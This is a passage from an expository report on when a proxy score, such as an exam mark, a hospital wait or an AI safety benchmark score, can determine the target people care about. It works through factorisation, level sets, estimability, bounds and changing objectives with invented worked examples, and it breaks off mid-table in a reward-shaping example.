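# When a proxy score cannot determine a safety-relevant target: factorisation, changing objectives and the limits of Goodhart's law

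## Systems, scores and targets

A proxy score is a number that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. A school uses an exam mark in place of a pupil's understanding. An AI developer uses the share of test prompts a model handles safely in place of the harm the model would do once the public has it. Because a score leaves out detail, two quite different pupils or models can get the same one. This does no damage if the differences are irrelevant to the decision at hand. In safety work they often are relevant, so it matters whether people can determine the quantity they need from the score.

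### An exam mark and what a pupil knows

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008), on educational testing, describes a magazine publisher who wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows too many words to test one by one, so the publisher picks 40 and counts how many each applicant gets right.

This case illustrates most of the terms used later. The *system*, written x, is the thing being judged, described in full. Here it is an applicant, including every word she does and does not know. The *target*, T, is the quantity the publisher needs to know, which is the size of her vocabulary. A *summary*, S, is a function that assigns each system a number or a short list of numbers, here a mark out of 40. A summary becomes a *proxy* when somebody uses it in place of a target, as the publisher does by hiring on the marks. Koretz also calls test scores proxies for fuller measures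 that are almost never available.

Applicants with equal marks on a vocabulary test need not have equal vocabularies. Koretz shows how much the choice of words matters by swapping "feckless" for "parsimonious", assuming the two are equally hard. The average mark over many applicants stays the same, but some individuals' marks rise or fall because they know one word and not the other. He still thinks that 40 well-chosen words give a reasonably good estimate of who has the stronger vocabulary. In *Measuring Up* (Anderson, 2008), an interview about his book of the same name, he said that a single score cannot give a comprehensive measure of a student's achievement, but that test scores are comparable between schools in a way that grades are not.

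A score's usefulness depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Koretz insists that validity is a property of the inferences drawn from test scores, not of the tests themselves. A good end-of-course statistics exam supports conclusions about how well a student knows statistics, but only weak ones about her mathematics as a whole. The *objective*, θ, specifies which target is meant, and T(x, θ) is the value of that target for system x. If a university switches from asking about the student's statistics to asking about her mathematics as a whole, θ changes. The student and her mark stay the same, but T(x, θ) may have a different value.

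Test designers use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes this definition from psychological testing and applies it to language models.

### An average wait and patients' health

The average waiting time in a hospital emergency department is less directly related to its target. The system is the department, including its staff, beds and every visit. The summary is the mean number of hours patients spend there. If the purpose of the department is to make people better, the target is what happens to their health.

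Suppose two departments each see ten patients. In one, every patient waits three hours. In the other, nine patients wait two hours and the tenth waits twelve. The mean wait is three hours in both. The *domain* is the set of systems that a claim about S and T covers, here only the two departments. A *level set* contains all the systems in the domain that share one value of the summary, so the two departments form the level set for a mean of three hours.

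Long waits vary a great deal between real hospitals. In *A new era for A&E targets* (2020), a comment for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, Morris and Sherlaw-Johnson found that fewer than 1% of patients waited more than 12 hours at 55 of the English trusts that run emergency departments, while more than 5% did at 12 others. The mean wait also closely tracked the share of patients who left or got a bed within four hours, so across these trusts it was a fair guide to another waiting-time measure.

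*Canadian in-hospital mortality for patients with emergency-sensitive conditions* points out that time-based measures leave out patient outcomes, and researchers have had trouble connecting the two. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, pooled 20 studies of "boarding", the time that admitted patients spend in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. For studies with a 12-hour threshold, the pooled death rate was 21.8%, but it dropped to 3.9% when they left out a single study. They warn that such figures establish neither a dangerous threshold nor a causal link. Hospital managers have no agreed rule for converting hours into deaths.

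A longer mean wait can accompany better care. At the sites that piloted new measures in England, patients who went home waited longer on average, but doctors admitted a smaller share of patients to a ward. Morris and Sherlaw-Johnson see this as a good sign because it suggests that more people were treated and went home without needing a hospital stay.

One response is to report more numbers. NHS England's *Clinically led review of UEC standards* (2021) proposed replacing a single measure of urgent and emergency care with ten, including separate mean times for admitted and non-admitted patients. The split makes sense because Morris and Sherlaw-Johnson found that admitted patients waited longer in every trust, with the difference ranging from 18 minutes to more than five hours. Ten numbers are still a summary, though, and whether they are enough again depends on the target.

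### A benchmark score and the harm a model does

An AI *benchmark* is a standard set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Here the system is a model, the summary is its benchmark score, and a safety-relevant target might be the rate of serious failures when people use the model for real work.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in the preprint *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* By their count, which they offer as indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand, 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. Such a score counts a mildly rude reply and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 68% test single, isolated exchanges, although people have long conversations with these models.

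Yu and colleagues describe a safety benchmark score as a proxy of a proxy. Designers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then turn the model's answers into a number. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, the harm its users encounter need not fall by half, because nobody has established how the scale relates to that harm. Two models with equal benchmark scores can also carry quite different risks, because some kinds of dangerous request are far more common than others in real use.

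Some scores do not reflect the ability that the test is meant to detect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), another preprint, examines R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model must label 571 records as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" exercises no judgement, yet it scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

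A benchmark's name is also not enough to determine which target it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks by how similarly they rank models. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, which suggests it may measure reasoning.

Combining several tests into one score requires choosing weights, and people with different priorities may reasonably choose different ones. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers areas such as creativity, money and emotional dependence, reports that parts of its model ranking changed when the benchmarks were weighted equally. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom when the positive measures were pooled, but at the top for supporting creativity.

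### Three models with one score

In an invented example that will recur in this report, three models answer two kinds of request, coding and medical. Each model has a failure rate on each kind, and here that pair of rates fully describes the system. The score is one minus the average of the two rates.

| Model | Coding failure rate | Medical failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
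| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

All three models score 0.90, so they form a single level set when the domain is A, B and C. The score therefore cannot help a clinic choose between them based on how often they fail on medical requests, although A fails on such requests nine times as often as C.

This pattern also occurs in real systems, though the figures are less tidy. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a preprint, tested how often nine language models break a data format specified in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed on 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of attempts, with overlapping statistical intervals, but their most common faults differed. GPT-4o-mini most often broke rules about the pattern of a piece of text, Sonnet 4.6 broke limits on length, and GPT-4o made an error that the paper calls schema mirroring. An engineer who has only the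 failure rate does not know which fault to repair.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a similar result for broader tests of knowledge. Some pairs of models with overall accuracy within five percentage points had different patterns of accuracy across subjects. In 29.5% of all the pairs compared, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports.

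### Reading a score and pushing it up

Discussions of proxies often conflate two questions: whether one can determine the target from the score, and what happens to the target when people or a training process increase the score.

Reading the target off the score concerns systems as they stand, so it can fail even when nobody is gaming the score. If the failure rates of A, B and C had been fixed before the score was invented, a score of 0.90 would still not determine the medical failure rate. A target *factors through* a summary when some rule turns each value of the summary into the right value of the target for every system in the domain. No such rule exists for these three models and their medical failure rates. "Non-factorisation" is a mathematical description of this situation, not the name of a recognised theorem.

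Raising the score means changing the systems or changing which ones get picked. Koretz's vocabulary test illustrates the first. Suppose somebody stops every applicant at the door and teaches them the 40 words on the test. Most of them now get high marks, and an attentive applicant with a weak vocabulary can outscore an inattentive one with a strong vocabulary. The test is the same, and nothing was wrong with its words, but the domain now includes people who know these 40 words far better than other words of equal difficulty. The publisher's estimate depended on such people being rare.

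The test had always left out most of the language. Koretz (Education Week, 2008) compares an achievement test to a political poll, which also samples a small part of something large, and says the omission is not a big problem when little depends on the result. When the stakes are high, schools have a reason to teach the sampled material at the expense of the rest, and scores then rise more than learning does.

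Goodhart's law, whose history and formal versions need separate treatment, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it for purposes of control, and it answers only the question about pushing the score up. (Its popular wording warns against turning a measure into a "target", by which it means a goal to aim at. Here the target is always T, the quantity one needs to know or improve.)

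The qualifier "tends to" matters in that sentence because optimising a proxy is not always harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on catastrophic risk, notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in existing data does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation, and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target. The outcome depends on the measure, the optimiser's options and the setting. Morris and Sherlaw-Johnson similarly suggest that a goal for the mean hospital wait could encourage staff to deal with the longest waiters, since that lowers the mean most, but they do not settle which patients would gain and which would lose.

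Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a preprint survey of 373 studies, use the term "proxy–target divergence" for cases where a proxy improves while an independently measured target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. On their account, a high proxy score cannot by itself show that the two have diverged, so detecting divergence requires measuring the target separately.

For example, suppose the developer of invented model B trains it until its score rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Its coding and medical failure rates might now both be 0.07, or they might be 0.01 and 0.13 respectively. Medical failures have become rarer in the first case and more common in the second, and the developer would have to measure them separately to find out which had happened.

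## When a score determines a target

The developer who trained model B up to a score of 0.93 could have skipped measuring its medical failures only if every model with that score had the same medical failure rate. In general, a score determines a target if and only if all models with the same score have the same target value.

### The criterion and its proof

The target T factors through the score S when some function h gives T(x) = h(S(x)) for every system x in the domain. This happens exactly when T is constant on every level set of S, meaning that any two systems with the same score also have the same target value.

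One direction is immediate. Suppose h exists, and x and y have the same score. Then T(x) = h(S(x)) = h(S(y)) = T(y).

For the other direction, suppose T is constant on every level set. For each score s that occurs in the domain, choose any system x with that score and let h(s) = T(x). The choice of x does not affect h(s), because all systems with score s lie in the same level set, so h is well defined. By construction, h(S(x)) = T(x) for every x in the domain.

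If two systems have equal scores but different targets, no function h from scores to targets can exist, because h would have to return two values for one input. A better statistical method or more data about other systems cannot change this. Confirming that a target does factor through the score is harder, because the condition covers every pair of systems in the domain, so a fifty-first model may produce a conflict even if the first fifty show none.

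*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the same criterion to reward learning, in which a program infers a *reward function* from data such as human behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a task. Here the reward function replaces the system, the data replace the score, and the target is whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function.

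Suppose the data are demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so nobody can tell from any number of demonstrations whether the rewards were doubled. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the program to act optimally, but it does to someone who wants to know the size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the ambiguity does not come from having a small sample.

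A different source of data has different level sets. Some models of human behaviour assume a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two reward functions remain indistinguishable if they lead such an expert to behave identically. But doubling the rewards makes this expert choose the better actions more consistently. An observer who knows how error-prone the expert is can therefore learn something about the size of the rewards from the expert's mistakes that they could not learn from perfect demonstrations.

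### The three models again

Models A, B and C from the earlier example all score 0.90, so a target that differs between any two of them does not factor through the score.

| Target | A | B | C | Constant on the level set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on an equal mix of requests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Medical failure rate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | No |
| Worse of the two failure rates | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | No |

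For an equal mix of coding and medical requests, the rule is h(s) = 1 − s. It follows from the definition of the score, so it works for every model, not only A and B. No rule works for the worse of the two rates, because A and B have the same score but differ in their worse rate.

A score of 0.90 does limit the worse of the two failure rates to between 0.10 and 0.20, because the rates must add up to 0.20 and neither can be negative. Every value in that range is possible. A manager who rejects any model with a failure rate above 0.25 can therefore accept this one on its score alone, but a manager whose limit is 0.15 needs more information.

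A score of 1.00 means both failure rates are zero, so it determines every target here, but a score of 0.50 allows any medical failure rate from 0 to 1.

A second number helps only if it distinguishes models that have the same first number. If the developer also publishes the higher of the two failure rates, a clinic can tell B from the other models. But A and C share both 0.90 and 0.18, so the clinic still cannot tell which of them fails often on medical requests. If the developer publishes the coding failure rate instead, the clinic can subtract it from 0.20 to get the exact medical failure rate.

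### Continuous scores and the Doob–Dynkin lemma

The proof above allows h to be any function, including one so irregular that some probabilities involving its output are undefined. This matters when scores vary continuously and the question is the probability that a target exceeds some limit. The Doob–Dynkin lemma gives the condition under which h can be chosen to be measurable, so that these probabilities are defined.

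The lemma concerns *events*, which are sets of systems that have a probability. The collection σ(S) contains every event that depends on the score alone, such as "the score lies between 0.85 and 0.90". A target T is σ(S)-*measurable* if every event about the target, such as "the failure rate exceeds 0.01", belongs to this collection. By the lemma, a real-valued target T is σ(S)-measurable if and only if T = h(S) for some measurable function h. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026), a preprint, interprets this to mean that if the target uses no more information than the score contains, some function recovers the target from the score.

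Taraldsen (2018), in *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma*, traces the result to a 1953 book by the mathematician Joseph Doob and proves several versions of it. His shortest proofs use the same method as the elementary one. They assign to each score the target value of a system with that score, then check that all systems with the same score have the same target value. This defines h only for scores that occur. For real-valued targets, h also extends to scores that no system in the domain has, but the data do not determine its values there. If no past model scored above 0.95, two rules can agree about all past models and disagree about the first one to score 0.97.

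### Scores that are weighted sums

Many scores are weighted sums, which lets us test whether they determine a target without searching for conflicting pairs. Let the vector x describe a system, for example by listing its failure rates on several kinds of request. Let each row of the matrix M hold the weights for one published number, so that Mx lists all the published numbers. A linear target is another weighted sum, c·x. If the domain contains all vectors x, the target factors through Mx exactly when c lies in the *row space* of M, meaning that c is a linear combination of M's rows.

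If c is a combination of the rows of M with coefficients a, then c·x = a·(Mx), so the same combination of the published numbers gives the target. If c is not a combination of the rows, it is the sum of a part in the row space and a non-zero remainder k perpendicular to every row, so Mk = 0. Adding k to x leaves every published number unchanged but raises the target by c·k, which is positive because it equals the squared length of k, so the systems x and x + k are a refuting pair.

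In the three-model example, M has one row, (½, ½), with coding first and medical second. The failure rate on an equal mix has c = (½, ½), the same as that row. The medical failure rate has c = (0, 1), which is not a multiple of the row, and the remainder k is (−½, ½). A step along k lowers the coding failure rate and raises the medical failure rate by the same amount. Model A is model B plus 0.16k, and model C is model B minus 0.16k. Failure rates must stay between 0 and 1, but the test still works as long as the domain leaves room for a small step along k. The worse of the two rates is not a linear target, so only the general criterion applies to it.

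Statisticians have long called this condition *estimability*. Their measurements are noisy, and a weighted sum of unknown parameters is estimable if some weighted sum of the measurements equals it on average, whatever the parameters are. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) states the same condition as a requirement that c be perpendicular to every vector that M sends to zero.

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), a preprint about memory in AI systems, adds that extra columns in the matrix never make a target estimable if it wasn't already. Each extra column represents one more detail in the description of the system. For example, splitting medical requests into ten specialties doesn't make the medical failure rate any easier to recover if only the overall average is published. Recovering that rate requires another measurement, which adds a row to the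 matrix.

Standard software can hide the problem because it returns an answer even when many solutions fit the data. One common method then picks the *minimum-norm* solution, the vector closest to zero. Of all the pairs of failure rates that average 0.10, the closest to zero is (0.10, 0.10). The method would give A, B and C a medical failure rate of 0.10, which is correct only for B.

### Knowing that a rule exists and knowing the rule

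If every system in the domain has a different score, each level set contains one system, so every target trivially factors through the score. For example, if models A, B and C have serial numbers 1, 2 and 3, the serial number determines the medical failure rate, and the function h is a table with three entries. Filling in the table requires measuring all three failure rates, so using serial numbers saves no work. The table also can't be used to predict the rate for a fourth model.

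Benchmark scores can be uninformative in the same way. If a developer publishes them to six decimal places, a few dozen models may well have no ties, and so no refuting pair, even if the score is unrelated to the target. The absence of ties is therefore poor evidence that the score is useful. A better test is to fit a simple rule on some of the models and see how well it predicts the target for the rest.

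A score may determine the target even when its user cannot work out the target from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In principle the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but an analyst who cannot decrypt them learns very little. The paper proposes measuring how much information a chosen family of prediction rules can extract, such as the rules that a particular kind of neural network can represent. A clinic using a benchmark score needs an h that it can find and apply, which is a stronger requirement than factorisation.

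### The choice of domain

Removing systems from the domain can remove refuting pairs but never creates new ones. If the domain contains only A and C, the score determines the worse of the two failure rates, because that rate is 0.18 for both systems, but the score no longer determines it if B is added back.

A regularity can also restrict the domain. Suppose that every model in the domain fails twice as often on medical requests as on coding requests. The average failure rate is then one and a half times the coding rate, so the medical rate is four thirds of the average. A model in this domain that scores 0.90 must therefore have a medical failure rate of about 0.133. A, B and C are all outside this domain.

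The statement "this score determines that target" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the domain. The mathematics does not determine which domain is right. A developer who found the two-to-one ratio in ten past models has to assume that the eleventh will share it. The score cannot confirm this, because a model without that ratio can also score 0.90.

### Recovering part of a target

Most scores narrow down a target without determining it. There are several ways to measure how much a score leaves undetermined, and they require different assumptions.

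An interval requires the least. Social scientists face a version of the three-model problem when they know a county's overall vaccination rate and the share of its residents in each political party, but not the rate for each party. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, describe the *method of bounds*, which Duncan and Davis introduced in 1953. It finds the lowest and highest group rates that are consistent with the totals. Applied to a test in which medical requests make up a share w and the overall failure rate is f, it puts the medical failure rate between

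max(0, (f − (1 − w)) / w) and min(1, f / w).

With w = 0.5 and f = 0.10, the interval runs from 0 to 0.20. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning every value between them is consistent with the data, so only further information can tighten them.

Elzayn and colleagues point out that such intervals are often wide. They narrow the intervals by assuming only the direction of certain differences. For example, a clinic that knows models never do better on medical requests than on coding requests can raise the lower end of its interval from 0 to 0.10.

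Elzayn and colleagues estimated Covid-19 vaccination rates by party in the United States. They assumed that local conditions reinforce whatever difference exists between Democrats and Republicans within a county, and checked the direction against about a million individual health records. They estimated a vaccination rate between 0.61 and 0.81 for Democrats and between 0.33 and 0.56 for Republicans. Their interval for the difference was about 67% narrower than the interval from the method of bounds, which included zero. The narrower interval depends on the assumption holding for people outside those records, which the records make plausible but do not prove.

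With a probability distribution over the systems in the domain, one can also calculate the typical error of a guess. Taraldsen uses the Doob–Dynkin lemma to show that the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the *conditional mean*, the average of the target over systems with the observed score. Its expected squared error is the average *conditional variance*, the spread of the target among systems with equal scores. This is zero exactly when the score determines the target, apart from cases with probability zero. If a clinic considers A, B and C equally likely, its best guess for the medical failure rate is 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.065.

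Suppose the score S and the target T are *jointly normal*, meaning roughly that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Scale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Then T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. Given S, only the second term is uncertain, so the remaining standard deviation of T is √(1 − ρ²) times the original.

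| Correlation | Share of variance the score accounts for | Share of standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% |

A correlation of 0.90 between score and target would be impressive for most benchmarks, but the target's standard deviation among systems with the same score would still be 44% of its standard deviation among all systems. Reducing this to 10% requires a correlation of about 0.995.

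Correlation is a less reliable guide to whether a score determines a target when the two are not jointly normal. If the score S is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the target is T = S², their correlation is zero even though S determines T completely. The opposite mistake, relying too much on a high correlation, matters more for safety, because a score can correlate strongly with the target among ordinary systems and still have large errors for a few unusual ones.

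*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty about T, usually in bits, from learning S, and it does not depend on a straight-line relationship. In symbols, I(S;T) = H(T) − H(T|S), where H(T) is the *entropy*, or uncertainty, of the target and H(T|S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. If the target has finitely many possible values, it factors through the score, apart from cases with probability zero, exactly when H(T|S) = 0. If A, B and C are equally likely, the medical failure rate has about 1.58 bits of entropy. The score removes none of it, because all three models have the same score. The worse of the two rates would remove about 0.92 bits, because it separates B from A and C, but not A from C.

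*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure to work out what an AI agent loses when it stores a goal in compressed form. In the paper's simplest example, an agent moves one step left or right at a time on a number line, and its compressed record of the goal is the distance to it. The distance determines how good the agent's position is, because that depends only on the number of steps remaining, but it does not determine which way to go. If the goal is equally likely to be one step to the left or one step to the right, the compressed record has lost exactly one bit of information that the agent needs.

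Hyeon and colleagues prove that the agent's expected error splits into two parts. Better training can reduce the first, but no amount of training can remove the second, which comes from the lost information. In their tests on the cube tasks of the OGBench benchmark, agents whose goal records came from learning to estimate values succeeded much less often than agents whose records came from learning to act, even though the value estimates were reliable.

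The *data processing inequality* is the general version of this limit. No processing of S, deterministic or random, can increase the information it contains about T. Once a developer has averaged two failure rates and discarded them, converting the average to a letter grade or feeding it to a neural network will not recover them. Skalse and colleagues prove a counterpart without probabilities, in which anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits all of its ambiguity. Under both results, someone can still add information from elsewhere, such as the developer's test logs.

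Two papers appear to disagree about this inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* claims that computation can "create usable information" and so invalidate the inequality, as when someone decrypts the intercepted messages. *Data Checklist* (2024), on testing datasets, argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second wording is better because the inequality concerns all the information in a message, whereas decryption increases how much a limited reader can extract. Such processing would not help with A, B and C, because their common score contains nothing that tells them apart.

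### Averages and rare catastrophic failures

An average is especially uninformative about rare, severe failures. Suppose a test has 10,000 requests, and in ten of them a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone.

| Model | Routine failures | Critical failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.990 |
| E | 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.990 |
| F | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.999 |

D and E have equal scores, but D answers every critical request safely and E answers none safely. F has the best score but is as dangerous as E on critical requests. The method of bounds indicates how good a score must be to offer any reassurance. Critical requests make up a fraction w = 0.001 of the test, so the upper bound f / w on their failure rate is below 1 only if the overall failure rate f is below 0.001.

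Giving critical requests more weight does not fully solve this problem. Lonkar (2026) proves a limit on this approach in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a single-author preprint with no experiments. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where confusing a letter in a paragraph matters far less than reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Its "compensatory masking" proposition covers any weighted average of two or more qualities, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. For any such average, there are two possible systems where the one with the higher average is worse on the critical quality.

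The proof constructs two systems. Let the critical quality have weight w. The first system scores 1 on every other quality and 0 on the critical one, so its weighted average is 1 − w. The second scores b on every quality, where 0 < b < 1 − w, so its average is b. With w = 0.05 and b = 0.90, the first system has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.90, even though it always fails on the critical quality.

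Giving the critical quality a larger weight w limits how far a system can fall short on it and still have the higher average. If the first system is worse on that quality by an amount g, it loses wg there and can gain at most 1 − w on everything else. It can score higher overall only if g is less than (1 − w)/w. A weight of 0.5 allows almost any shortfall, while a weight of 0.8 allows only shortfalls below 0.25. At 0.8, the average mostly measures the critical quality, and publishing that quality separately would be simpler.

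The proposition shows that such a pair is possible, but does not show that it is common. If real systems that are good at most things are also good at the critical one, an average may rank them correctly most of the time. Lonkar therefore argues that composite scores can be useful for ranking systems that have already passed a separate check on each critical quality, but cannot replace those checks. His acceptance rule requires a system to stay within an error limit for each critical kind of information and to reach a minimum average score.

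Separate checks need enough cases. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Model D made no errors on ten critical requests, so its limit is about 26%. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free trials, and more if the trials resemble one another, as pages from a single bank statement do. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by adding cases, but D and E would still tie on an average that mixes critical and routine failures, however precisely testers measured it.

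### What a judge cannot tell apart

All of these scores depend on someone being able to recognise a failure. A person or another AI model reads each answer and decides whether it is acceptable, and this judge may miss differences too. Mahran (2026), in the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a judge by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart, which he calls the *cells* of its partition. His lemma is that anything a judge computes from what it perceives is constant on each cell, so the judge must reach the same conclusion about any two inputs that look identical to it. This is the easy direction of the factorisation criterion, with the judge's perception in place of the score.

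Mahran calls a test *gradable* by a judge if any two cases the judge cannot tell apart have the same acceptable replies. Suppose two prompts ask for the dose of a medicine, one for a child who weighs 10 kilograms and the other for a child who weighs 30, and the judge's screen cuts off each prompt before the weight. The correct doses differ, so the test is not gradable by this judge. A reply that gives the heavier child's dose gets the same verdict in both cases, and the verdict is wrong in one of them.

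A second judge helps only if it separates cases that the first one merges. Mahran calls the combined partition of several judges their *join*, in which two inputs stay together only if no judge can tell them apart. A colleague who can see the whole prompt would catch the wrong dose. Ten more judges with the same cut-off screen would each have to give both prompts the same verdict, so their agreement would not help detect the error.

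## When the objective changes and the score does not

Suppose a developer picks model A for a service whose users ask equal numbers of coding and medical questions. A year later, 90% of the questions are about coding. The model and its score of 0.90 have not changed, but it now fails less often because it is better at coding than at medicine. If the developer had picked model C, the same change would have made failures more common.

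### Two claims about T(x, θ)

In T(x, θ), the system x is the model, and the objective θ now includes the share of each kind of request. The score S(x) depends only on x.

If at least one system x has different targets under two objectives, θ₁ and θ₂, then no function of the score S(x) alone gives the right target under both. Such a function h would have to satisfy both h(S(x)) = T(x, θ₁) and h(S(x)) = T(x, θ₂), which is impossible because T(x, θ₁) ≠ T(x, θ₂).

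The second claim is about someone who knows θ and can therefore use a different rule for each objective. They can recover the target under every objective if and only if, for each θ, T(·, θ) is constant on the level sets of S. This is the earlier factorisation criterion applied to each objective separately.

The first claim is trivial. It would hold even if S(x) were a complete description of the model, including every answer it would ever give, because no description of a model contains next year's mix of requests. Its only practical implication is that developers should publish the objective along with the score.

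The second claim has more substance because it separates changes that a user can correct for from those they can't. Suppose the target is the expected number of failures per day, and the service grows from 1,000 requests a day to 5,000 while the mix of requests stays equal. For a model that scores 0.90, the target rises from 100 to 500. No function of the score alone gives both numbers, but a user who also knows the daily number of requests, N, can calculate the target as N(1 − s), where s is the score. If the mix changes instead, a user who knows the new mix and the score still cannot work out the failure rate.

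### When coding requests rise to 90%

Let c and m be a model's failure rates on coding and medical requests, and let q be the share of requests about coding. The expected failure rate is qc + (1 − q)m.

| Model | Score | Expected failure, 50% coding | 90% coding | 10% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.164 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0.036 |

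At 90% coding, C fails more than four times as often as A. At 10% coding, the order is reversed.

The score still limits the failure rate. A score of 0.90 means c and m add up to 0.20, so at 90% coding the expected failure rate is 0.9c + 0.1(0.20 − c), or 0.02 + 0.8c. Since c can range from 0 to 0.20, the failure rate can range from 0.02 to 0.18.

A smaller change in the mix leaves less uncertainty. At 55% coding, the failure rate is between 0.09 and 0.11, which may be precise enough for many purposes. A higher score also helps. When coding goes from 50% to 90% of requests, its share grows by a factor of 1.8. No other kind of request grows by more, so the failure rate can be at most 1.8 times what it was, or 0.018 for a model that scores 0.99. The same reasoning works for any number of kinds of request, as long as the model's failure rate on each kind stays the same. But the limit is much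 weaker when a rare kind becomes common. If requests about drug doses go from 0.1% to 5% of use, the limit rises to 50 times the old failure rate.

If the developer doesn't know what the new mix will be, they can average the expected failure rate over the possible mixes. Because the rate is linear in q, this average equals the rate at the average mix. If the coding share is as likely to rise from one half as to fall by the same amount, all three models have an average failure rate of 0.10, and the score determines that average. *All I know is Goodhart* makes a similar argument about an AI agent that knows its proxy differs from the true objective. If the agent considers every possible difference exactly as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel out, and it maximises the proxy as if the proxy were the true objective. Even slight knowledge of the direction of the difference stops them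 from cancelling out. For example, a developer who thinks coding requests are more likely to rise than fall should expect fewer failures from A than from C.

Even when A and B have the same average failure rate, their risks can differ. B's failure rate is 0.10 for any mix of requests, while A's could rise to 0.18 if every request were medical. A cautious developer might prefer B, but could not identify it from the score.

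### Thresholds, harms and preferences

A change in the mix changes the weights of a target. A developer who kept the separate failure rates can apply the new weights without running another test. Other changes to the objective require different records.

If a clinic raises the minimum score it accepts from 0.85 to 0.92, the score still determines whether a model passes. It may no longer do so if the threshold that changes is part of the scoring rule. Suppose graders rate the harm in each reply from 0 to 5, the developer counts ratings of 3 or more as failures, and the clinic then decides that a 2 is also unacceptable. Every old failure is still a failure, so the old failure rate is a lower bound on the new one. The old rate doesn't show how many replies got exactly 2, but the developer can count them if the individual ratings still exist.

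The clinic might also start counting a new kind of harm, such as revealing a patient's details. If the developer kept the replies, graders can check them for this harm. But if no test prompt contained patient details, the developer can't tell from the old replies how often the model would reveal them, and needs new tests. In terms of weighted sums, the new target depends on an entry in the system's description that none of the published numbers depend on, so the target is outside their row space.

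Finally, the model may start serving people with different preferences. Suppose it refuses to state the maximum dose of a drug. Parents using a public website may consider this a sensible precaution, while hospital pharmacists may consider it a failure. The developer would have to judge the same replies again by the pharmacists' standards, and might not know what those standards are. The developer can detect a change in the mix of requests by counting them, but has to infer preferences from what people do or how they answer questions.

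### Inferring what someone wants

Skalse and colleagues judge whether such an inference is good enough by applying the factorisation criterion, with reward functions in place of systems and data in place of scores. Each level set is then an *equivalence class* of reward functions R that would produce the same data f(R). The data are enough to compute some g(R) if g has the same value throughout each class, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

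*Potential shaping* produces reward functions that are equivalent for many purposes. To apply it, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s of a task, with zero for states in which the task is over. Then change the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

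Suppose a courier can go straight from the depot to a customer or stop halfway. The discount rate is 0.9, and Φ is 2 at the depot, 10 at the halfway stop and 0 at the customer.

| Step or route | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 3 |
| Depot to halfway stop | 0 | 7 |
| Halfway stop to customer | 8 | −2 |
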